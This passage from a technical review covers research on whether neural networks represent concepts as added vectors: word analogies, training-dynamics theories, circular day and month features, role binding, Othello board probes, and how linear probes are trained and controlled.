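The steps from king to queen and from man to woman both divide the ratio by 3, so both subtract 1.10 from its logarithm. The raw ratios do not add, because the first step lowers the ratio by 1.8 and the second by only 0.2. For a female neighbour such as "princess", both steps multiply the ratio by 3, so both add 1.10 to the logarithm. In the table of logarithms, king − man + woman therefore equals queen for every neighbour.

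The raw ratios contain an interaction term, whose size is the product of the two strengths (here 0.4). An embedding has few dimensions, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in its table. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the interaction between the first two has strength 0.72, so an embedding of the raw ratios captures it long before the third attribute. The logarithms contain no interactions, and with d attributes they need at most d + 1 dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, embeddings of the logarithms solved more analogies than embeddings of the raw ratios. They measured accuracy on the Google test set, and this accuracy depends only partly on the direction of the offsets.

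The model also explains why analogies still work after researchers delete the word pairs that illustrate them. The gender direction depends on how "king" and "queen" each co-occur with every other word in the table, so deleting the entry for "king" and "queen" together hardly changes it. Korchinski and colleagues deleted such entries from the Wikipedia table and lost little accuracy. Random errors in the table also do little harm, because the strength of an attribute's pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after the researchers added noise and discarded 85 per cent of the words.

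A systematic interaction would not average out in this way. If being royal changed how gender affects a word's neighbours, the logarithms would not add, however large the text. The model excludes such interactions by assumption. It also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that apply only within a category.

### Conditions for an exact analogy

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked in the opposite direction, asking what must be true of a text for an analogy to hold exactly. Their central quantity is csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y). Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises, so equal csPMI means equal distance. For man : woman :: king : queen, they require three things:

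- csPMI(man, woman) = csPMI(king, queen).
- csPMI(man, king) = csPMI(woman, queen).
- The four words' rows in the PMI table lie in one plane.

The first two conditions make opposite sides of the figure equally long, and the third makes the figure flat. (Strictly, a crossed, bow-tie arrangement of the four points also meets all three, so they are necessary but not quite sufficient.)

Ethayarajh and colleagues derive this result by assuming that the vectors reproduce the table without error, that neighbour vectors are rescaled copies of word vectors, and that every word in the analogy is equally likely to appear near another occurrence of itself. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions generally cannot reproduce a table for tens of thousands of words exactly. In their tests, csPMI and closeness in the embedding had a correlation of just over 0.5.

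Ethayarajh and colleagues had criticised earlier theories on similar grounds. Arora and colleagues (2016) had assumed that word vectors point evenly in all directions, and Gittens and colleagues (2017) had assumed that all words are equally frequent. Allen and Hospedales (2019) then objected to the strong assumptions of Ethayarajh and colleagues. Fournier and Dunbar thought it unlikely that the four words in an analogy would lie in one plane, because real offsets are so far from parallel.

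Fournier and Dunbar also tested Allen and Hospedales's own theory, in which an analogy works because "king" and "woman" together have the same neighbours as "man" and "queen" together. In a Wikipedia sample of 100 million characters, only 16 per cent of the word pairs the theory relies on occurred in the same five-word window. Vectors trained on the same sample with the same window still did as well as expected on analogies. Even when both pairs occurred, the correct pair usually ranked in the millions among 100 million candidates.

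Most of these theories require that changing one attribute of a word multiply each neighbouring word's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on the word's other attributes. Real text seems to meet this requirement loosely at best, since even the offsets for inflection are only weakly parallel.

### Predicting the next word

A language model learns the probability of the next word given its context. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models this with binary concepts. Each word corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, and a context fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". As in Park and colleagues' theory, the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of the dot product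 between a context vector and a word vector.

Jiang and colleagues' first explanation of linearity resembles the theories of word counts. The log odds of "king" against "queen" in some context equal the context vector's dot product with king − queen. If these log odds are the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open, then all the differences have the same dot product with all of those context vectors. The differences can therefore vary only in directions orthogonal to all of those context vectors. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. They concede that it is too strict for language, where the odds of a female word depend on what the text is about.

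The second route needs no such match and relies on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A context that fixes the gender as male gives "queen" a probability of zero. The exponential formula can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing the dot product between the context vector and king − queen. Earlier work had shown that when a vector keeps growing in this way, its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes of context with the widest gap. In the simplified problem that Jiang and colleagues analyse, king − queen and man − woman are trained on the same two contexts, one fixing the gender as male and the other as female. Because the maximum-margin solution is unique, both differences converge to the same direction. When the context vectors are also trained and start out orthogonal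 and equally long, the difference between them converges to that direction too.

Much of this result comes from the simplification. The proof covers one concept at a time and leaves every other concept open, so nothing in the problem could give gender a different direction for royalty. Without this simplification, as the researchers' three-concept example shows, a model that learns contexts for only the first two concepts can give the second concept one direction when the first is on and another when it is off. The model needs a wider range of contexts to separate the two concepts. The theorem also covers only directions, not lengths.

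Simulations suggest that the tendency also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them, and the average cosine between word-vector differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. The representations were still linear when they left out some contexts or some combinations of concepts. In Llama-2, they compared the average difference between the vectors for sentences and their translations with differences between word vectors. The French–Spanish sentence difference aligned best with closely related word concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

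Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs, like Park and colleagues' theorems, cover only the last layer because the formula contains only the context vector just before the output.

### How much interaction survives training

The theories so far describe conditions under which concepts add exactly. Yang and colleagues calculate how far a network falls short when the conditions fail. They return to shape and colour, and to the ratio |d|²/|a|² between the squared lengths of the interaction term and the shape vector. Call this ratio νx in the inputs and νy in the targets, the outputs that the network has to learn. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they prove that parallelism in the hidden layer ends at

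parallelism = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

If νx = νy = 1/4, the square root is 1/4 and parallelism is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, the value in the original shape-and-colour example. If νy = 0, parallelism is 1 whatever the inputs are. This happens when the network has to report shape and colour as two separate labels, because the targets then add exactly. If the network only has to report whether an object belongs to the group of red squares and blue circles, the target is pure interaction, and parallelism tends to −1 as long as the inputs contain some interaction.

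The square root comes from how the network learns. Each component of the representation grows on its own. Let λ be its strength (its squared length, up to a constant), and let x and y be the strengths of the same component in the inputs and targets. Then

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is a constant that is larger when training penalises large output weights less. Once λ is large, the right-hand side is close to 2xy/(γλ), and the solution grows in proportion to √(xy). The ratio between the interaction and the shape component therefore settles at √(νx·νy).

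Early in training, λ is small and each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. If shape has the stronger signal, it grows first, and parallelism rises above its final value before the interaction catches up. Smaller initial weights bring parallelism closer to 1 and keep it there longer. So a network can look almost perfectly additive at one checkpoint and become less additive with further training. Yang and colleagues confirmed that smaller initial weights led to a higher peak in parallelism in small image networks trained on synthetic pictures of coloured objects.

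Depth brings the representation closer to the targets. With L hidden layers, the final ratio is νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1)), which reduces to √(νx·νy) when L = 1. Suppose νx is 1/4 and νy is 1/16, so that the inputs have a parallelism of 0.6 and the targets 0.88. A network with one hidden layer reaches a parallelism of 0.78, and one with seven reaches 0.86. Adding layers cannot raise parallelism above that of the targets, and it lowers parallelism when the targets are less additive than the inputs. In the image networks, where the labels were more additive than the images, parallelism was higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

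Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, two common families of these functions multiply parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1, so they can reduce it but never increase it. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, separate labels no longer guarantee perfect parallelism. Under some further symmetry assumptions, parallelism reaches 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the concept signal.

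Yang and colleagues tested the weakening effect in two large models by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured. In DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, the parallelism of shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, parallelism rose for all 18 translation concepts tested, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. For 17 of the 18, probes built in one context also transferred to another at least as well as with the nonlinearity in place, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These results support the claim about nonlinearities, but the formula for final parallelism remains untested in language models. Using it would require estimates of νx and νy for text. Yang and colleagues warn that νy may be substantial in next-word prediction, where the target is one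 word drawn from many possible continuations.

The theory assumes that the shape, colour and interaction vectors are orthogonal, and that the training data contain all four combinations of shape and colour equally often, so the network has already seen red squares. The formula describes how the network arranges combinations it has seen, and doesn't guarantee the same arrangement for a combination missing from the training data.

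### Working back from generalisation

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from success on missing combinations and derive the geometry it requires. They take a fixed network and train one linear probe per concept on some of the combinations. They then impose three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** the probes have a region of the space for every combination of concept values.
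- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets give every input the same probabilities.

For binary concepts, they prove that if a network meets all three conditions, its representations are exact sums of one vector per concept, and changing one concept moves the representation in a direction orthogonal to the change for any other concept. The permitted training sets can be very small. For example, one contains only a starting combination and every combination that differs from it in one concept.

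The proof is easiest to follow with shape and colour. If we start from the blue circle and add the blue square and the red circle, the shape probe has only one square to learn from. Gradient descent leads to the maximum-margin probe, so the blue square lies exactly on the edge of the margin, with a score of +1. From a different starting combination, another object is the only example of its shape and must also lie on the edge. Stability means the probe is the same each time, so both squares score exactly +1 and both circles exactly −1, whatever their colour.

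A maximum-margin probe also points along the shortest line between the two classes. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two objects that differ only in shape. The shape step is therefore the same vector for red and blue objects, so the interaction term is zero. Changing the colour doesn't change the shape score, so the colour step is orthogonal to the shape step.

The result depends mostly on stability, which is a very demanding condition. The original shape-and-colour network has an interaction term of length 0.5 and a parallelism of 0.6. A maximum-margin shape probe trained on its blue circle, blue square and red circle gives the unseen red square a score of 1/3, well below the blue square's +1 but on the correct side of zero. By symmetry, the same happens for colour and for every other starting combination. The network therefore meets the first two requirements even though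 its concepts do not add. With the other lengths unchanged, transfer fails only when the interaction term is longer than about 0.71, which corresponds to a parallelism of 1/3.

Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and give more examples in which classification is perfect but the concepts don't add. They argue that any robust system needs something like stability, because otherwise a decision boundary may run arbitrarily close to real inputs. They also acknowledge that in their theory probes are retrained many times on a fixed network, whereas in practice developers train the network itself once, on one dataset.

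The researchers then measured how closely existing vision models match this geometry. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP is similar to CLIP, while DINO learns from images alone. For each concept value, such as a particular colour, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value. Within the directions that the probes use, sums of these averages explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variation between images, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Every model beat the baseline on every dataset, but about half of the variation remained unexplained by sums of concept vectors.

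Steps for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Steps for the same concept had cosines of 0.53 to 0.55, which is far from parallel.

To test generalisation, the researchers trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on the held-out combinations in all three datasets and over a wide range of training fractions. This agrees with the theory, although better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other. The researchers fitted the sums to all the combinations, so only the accuracy figures test generalisation to unseen ones.

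### Frequency in the training data

None of these theories specifies the amount of text a language model needs. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for that amount in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public. They studied factual relations, such as country and capital, and counted how often the two terms occurred in the same stretch of training text.

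They used a looser notion of linearity than addition. For each relation, they estimated a matrix W and a vector b such that o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the representation of the subject ("France") at a middle layer and o is the final representation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). This amounts to adding a fixed vector only when W leaves s unchanged. They fitted the map on eight examples and then used it to edit the subject's representation. For example, an edit could aim to make a model asked what Miles Davis plays answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Their main measure was the share of edits that succeeded.

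This share correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. In the two larger models, edits succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on average once the pairs in a relation occurred together at least 1,000 to 2,000 times. OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. It made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

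Below the threshold, linear maps formed less reliably. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time after five examples, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Its training data mentioned a star and its constellation together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently has a way of recalling these facts that a single linear map does not capture. However, models generally know frequent facts best, and Merullo and colleagues did not vary the training data, so they could not separate the effect of frequency from that of knowledge.

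This can be consistent with the finding that analogies survive the deletion of "king" and "queen" as a pair, because a model can infer that "queen" is female from thousands of other words. It can hardly learn that Paris is the capital of France, however, without seeing the two together. How much direct evidence a direction needs probably depends on whether the concept is a general attribute or a list of separate facts.

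### When concepts should add

The theories predict that two concepts will add when each has the same effect on what the network must predict, whatever the value of the other. In theories of text, this means that each concept multiplies probabilities by a constant factor, or equivalently adds a constant amount to the log odds. In Yang and colleagues' theory, it means that the concepts interact little in the target. Idioms such as "hotdog" are poor candidates, but verb tense is a good one because "yesterday" becomes more likely near almost any verb in the past tense. Inflections such as tense did show the most consistent offsets in word2vec.

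The training data must also vary each concept while the others stay fixed, often enough for the network to learn its effect. If nearly all the royal words in a text were male, little would force the network to give royalty and gender separate directions. When these conditions hold, additivity should increase towards the layers where the network has to output the concepts separately, with some loss at each nonlinearity.

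For goals, these predictions depend on whether the other goals present change the behaviour that each one calls for. "Answer in French" and "answer briefly" change mostly different things about a reply, so their vectors have a fair chance of adding. "Be brief" and "explain every step" conflict over length, and the right response to both is a compromise that neither instruction specifies alone. The target then contains an interaction between the two goals, and a network that learned to add their vectors exactly would do the task badly.

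## Concepts and combinations that do not add

Addition can fail in three ways. The values of a single concept, such as the days of the week, may lie on a curve, so that adding the same vector to each day doesn't give the next. A sum may contain the right concepts but not how they relate, so that it doesn't distinguish "a cat on a person" from "a person on a cat". A concept may also be easy to read in every setting but have a different direction in each. Defenders of linear representation reply that choosing better features can remove such failures.

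### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Something described by two coordinates may still be two separate features, as latitude and longitude are. They therefore counted a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation of the axes would split it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together.

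On such a circle, adding the vectors for two days does not give a third day. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Their sum, (1.62, 0.78), lies outside the circle, midway between them in angle. January and July, on opposite sides of a circle of months, add up to zero. The step from one day to the next also changes around the circle. From Monday to Tuesday it is (−0.38, 0.78), but from Thursday to Friday it is (0, −0.87), and the cosine between the two is −0.90. Adding Monday's step to Thursday gives a point that is still closest to Thursday. No single vector can take every day to the next, because seven steps lead back to the start, so seven times the vector, and therefore the vector itself, would have to be zero.

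Rotating every point by 51.4 degrees does take each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. The rotation sends (x, y) to (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y), which is linear, but how it moves a point depends on where the point is. The number of days to move may also vary from question to question. If the starting day is at angle α and the number of days corresponds to angle β, the first entry of the answer is cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The network then has to multiply entries of the two representations, which it cannot do by adding vectors.

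In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary text can produce these circles. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so it is the same for January and February as for November and December. A table of these values for every pair of months is then a sum of cosine waves in the distance between months. Each wave is also a table of dot products, since cos(α − β) is the dot product of the points at angles α and β on a circle. Training makes the dot products of word vectors match the full table, so a month's vector consists of its positions on several circles. The slowest wave, which completes one cycle a year, gives the largest circle, and the faster ones add ripples. For historical years, which do not repeat in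 a cycle, the theory predicts a rippled open curve.

The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the season. Analogies similarly remain after their word pairs are deleted. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, chord statistics stay roughly the same under transposition and inversion, and the theory correctly predicts that the embeddings place major and minor chords on interleaved circles.

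### Whether models rotate

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then replaced the starting day's position on the circle and averaged out the rest of the activation. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle encodes the starting day. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having one is not enough to solve the task.

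In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle of months. Given "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from months into plain sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. At the position where the model gives its answer, the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

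The model represents numbers as points on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The number 14, for example, is four tenths of the way round the circle of period 10. A group of 28 neurons computes the sum, with a separate cluster for each period, so even plain arithmetic in this model is not vector addition.

### Points between the days

Adding a vector can still change one day into another. Adding the difference between the Tuesday and Friday averages to the Tuesday average gives the Friday average by definition, and the curve matters only for the points in between. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two routes between days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Probability jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line, but passed through the days in order along a curve fitted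 through the seven averages. They conclude that steering should follow the curve.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the points between the days mean anything. When they moved the representation around the same kind of curve at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. A point between Monday and Tuesday would most naturally mean late on Monday, and Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" does shift the representation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train by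 less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length along a separate direction for time of day made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The day and the time of day thus have nearly orthogonal directions, which suits addition. Another of their results also supports addition. They took thousands of web excerpts ending in the name of a day, copied each excerpt with each of the other six days, and compared the representations in the plane of the circle. Changing the preceding text mostly moved all seven days together. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter of a given day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. About seven eighths of the squared scatter was therefore a shift common to all the days, and at most an eighth was interaction. "Tuesday" adds fairly well to its context, even though no single vector moves every day to the next.

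### Changes of meaning as rotations

Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere, and adding a fixed vector to an embedding generally moves it off the sphere. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2026) use rotations instead. They take the arc from each sentence's embedding to its negation's, rotate the arcs to start at a common reference point, and average them. To negate a new sentence, they rotate the average arc to start at that sentence's embedding and follow it to its end, so the displacement depends on the starting point.

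Across three embedding models and seven languages, the predicted embedding of the negated sentence had a mean cosine similarity of 0.788 with its actual embedding. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close before any rotation, and the cosine alone is weak evidence for the method. Freenor and Alvarez treat the method as extending the linear representation hypothesis to curved spaces. They report that changes such as negation and politeness give consistent results whichever is applied first, as with addition.

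### Position stored as size

A network can also encode a concept by the length of a vector instead of its direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorise up to nine random symbols in a single state vector and then repeat them. In the smallest networks, a symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the vector's length. Decimal numbers work similarly, since 37 and 73 contain the same digits at different scales. Csordás and colleagues call this representation an onion, because one has to peel off the largest layer to read the next.

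They tested this by trying to replace the symbol at a chosen position. One method assumed that each position has its own set of dimensions, and the other added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position:

| Units in the network | Success with separate dimensions | Success with scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
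| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The onion is a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, but it is still additive. The successful edits add vectors, and the state is roughly a sum of one scaled vector per position. However, no direction belongs only to "A in second place", so no linear probe can isolate that fact, just as no threshold on a number can show whether its last digit is 7. Larger networks gave each position its own dimensions, so the onion probably arises because smaller networks have too few. For recurrent networks trained to repeat real words, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) proposes a spiral, in which a shrinking length and a rotation together encode position.

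### Who did what to whom

If a network represented a scene as the sum of the vectors for everything in it, "a person on a cat" and "a cat on a person" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Suppose the shape-and-colour network, with its baseline m and interaction term d, represents a scene as the sum of the vectors for its objects. The vector for a red square with a blue circle is then 2m + 2d, and the vector for a red circle with a blue square is 2m − 2d. If shape and colour add perfectly, d is zero and the two vectors are identical. In the original example, where d has length 0.5, they are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Only the interaction term distinguishes the two scenes, although it also caused the error in the prediction for an unseen red square.

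CLIP has this weakness when it matches pictures with captions. Darina Koishigarina, Arnas Uselis and Seong Joon Oh reported in 2025 that CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model (one that ignores word order) when it compares pictures with captions, but not within pictures or captions alone. The embeddings therefore seem to retain some information about which property or role belongs to which object, but CLIP makes little use of it when matching a picture to a caption. Haider Al-Tahan and colleagues found that making vision-language models larger does not make them better at relations, but that the right training objective helps. Sonthalia and colleagues cite both papers.

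A possible repair is to give each position its own vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) look for such a scheme, which co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure (a filler) and each position (a role) has a vector. For each filler and its role, the scheme multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a longer vector of products. It then adds these longer vectors together. Let the subject role be (1, 0), the object role (0, 1), "cats" (2, 1) and "dogs" (1, 3). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1, 1, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 3, 2, 1). If no role vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear operation recovers every filler exactly, even when the roles are not orthogonal. The onion fails this condition because its roles are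 single numbers, which are all multiples of one another.

In this scheme, representations add over filler–role pairs rather than over fillers and roles separately. The vector that changes "cats" to "dogs" in the subject position differs from the one that does so in the object position, and their parallelism equals the cosine between the two role vectors. That cosine is zero in the example, although the final linear map that McCoy and colleagues allow can change the angles. A steering vector for "dogs" extracted from subjects may therefore be useless for objects.

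McCoy and colleagues fitted such sums to the representations of seven language models. When they replaced the models' own vectors with the fitted ones, the models' behaviour changed little, if at all. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The sums also worked for combinations that were missing from the fitting data, such as sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

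That last result is evidence against a simpler fix, in which "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have unrelated vectors. Plain addition would then work, but the network would need a separate vector for every word in every position, and the vector for "scientist as object" would not help predict the vector for "scientist as subject".

### One number, several directions

A concept can have different directions in different settings, much as it can in different roles. Sonthalia and colleagues found that directions in vision models held within one kind of image but often did not carry over to another. In one model, trained on labelled images, each kind of image had a clear direction for the change from two to three, but the direction learned from one kind did no better than chance on another in 8 of 12 cases. For the change from clean to dirty, this happened in 11 of 12 cases. In CLIP, the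 directions did better than chance in every case for number and in all but one for cleanliness.

The results also depended on the concept. Directions carried over between settings in 99 per cent of tests for the change from dog to horse and in 95 per cent for young to old, but in only 47 per cent for two to three and 18 per cent for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the first two involve visible cues that are shared across settings. A horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and both faces and hands wrinkle with age. Three dots and a handwritten 3 share no such cue. Small samples may also explain some of the failures, since attributes such as dryness had only 30 images per value in each setting.

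Even where a shared direction exists, it may be of little use for addition. Dividing each cosine between kinds by the cosine within the kind under test roughly corrects for other differences between images. The corrected values run from about 0.15 for dots and fingers to 0.41 for dots and spheres in CLIP, and from 0.26 for dots and digits to about 0.7 for dots and spheres in SigLIP. As with word offsets of equal length, a vector from another setting brings a representation closer to its target only when parallelism is above 0.5. Of these pairings, only dots and spheres in SigLIP exceeds that threshold.

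For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions between settings. Better models may therefore be less fragmented, but this is a correlation across existing models, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim a causal effect.

### Mine and yours

Defenders of linear representation can reply that a failure comes from testing for the wrong feature. Their best example is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes this small language model, which was trained only to predict legal moves from earlier moves. Non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly.

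Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes had scored 62 to 75 per cent with the old labels, which is weak because guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game already gives 62 per cent. With the new labels, they reached 91 per cent at the first layer and over 99 per cent at later ones.

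The two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is. If colour and turn are each written as +1 or −1, ownership is their product, and colour is likewise the product of ownership and turn. If the network represents ownership and turn additively, decoding colour is like decoding whether an object belongs to the group of red squares and blue circles. No linear probe can do either from a perfectly additive representation.

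There are good reasons to accept the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found almost the same accuracies, points out that the legality of a move depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The rules would therefore have suggested these labels before anyone trained a probe. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the directions. They added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream to flip a disc, then compared the model's moves with those legal on the altered board. Average errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, close to the 0.12 achieved by an earlier, non-linear method.

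The same reply becomes untestable if it allows a new feature for every interaction. If "red square or blue circle" counts as a feature with its own vector d, the four averages are exact sums of feature vectors in any network. More generally, n yes-or-no concepts have 2ⁿ combinations, and a baseline plus one vector for every possible product of concepts fits any arrangement of them. Treating "three in digits" and "three in fingers" as separate concepts has the same effect. Such a description cannot predict a held-out combination. If red squares are held out, for example, d cannot be computed, because computing it requires the red-square average.

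Lee and colleagues' rule that a claim must name its feature prevents this only if researchers choose the feature before they see the test. There must also be far fewer features than combinations. The Othello labels meet this second condition because 192 vectors, three per square, describe an enormous number of boards. The probes were also accurate on 1,000 games outside their training data. A circle of weekdays can count as linear if its two coordinates are the features, but the step from one day to the next is still a rotation.

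## What linear probes establish

Much of the evidence that language models represent truth, harm or preference as directions comes from linear probes. A probe's accuracy depends on both the model and the examples researchers use to train and test the probe. The procedure below is typical, and each step affects how the final accuracy should be interpreted.

### Training and testing a probe

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests. The training data were 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the residual stream after one layer over the last eight tokens (words or pieces of words), giving a vector x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending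 on the model. Logistic regression then found weights w and an offset b that made the score w·x + b positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones, as far as possible. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two class averages, which turns a concept vector into a probe. In both cases, only the component of x along w affects the score.

Accuracy on the training examples is uninformative here because a probe with this many weights can memorise them. Except when the points are specially arranged, a flat boundary can split n points in n − 1 or more dimensions in every possible way. With 450 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe could fit its training set perfectly even if the labels were random. Tsatsos therefore held out one type of prompt at a time, together with the unsafe prompts that shared its vocabulary, and chose the layer without looking at the held-out group.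 In four base models, the probes reached an average AUC between 0.88 and 0.93. An AUC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Readable but perhaps unused

The probe result shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that the model's later layers use it, because the researcher chose the labels and fitted the probe's weights. Tsatsos's labels mark which requests a well-calibrated model should refuse, but the experiment did not measure whether these models refuse them.

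In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether spatial relations can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses them. They gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The researchers then added a relation's vector to the activations just before the model answered a question about where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind".

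A relation can therefore be easy to read with a probe even when adding its vector has almost no effect. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but steering worked far worse for "behind", which is a single word. These failures don't prove that the information goes unused, because the added vector may have been the wrong one. The successes are ambiguous too, because a trial counted as a success if the answer contained the right word. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would pass this test without changing the model's representation of where the cup is.

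### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Even on new examples, a probe may succeed mainly because of what it learned in its own training, rather than what the model represents. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same in the training and test data. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. If it learns them nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about the model.

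A simpler control is to shuffle the labels of the training examples. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. The average AUC was 0.78 with the real labels and 0.49 with shuffled labels. This shows that the real labels correspond to something in the activations, but it could be superficial, such as the vocabulary of correct answers.

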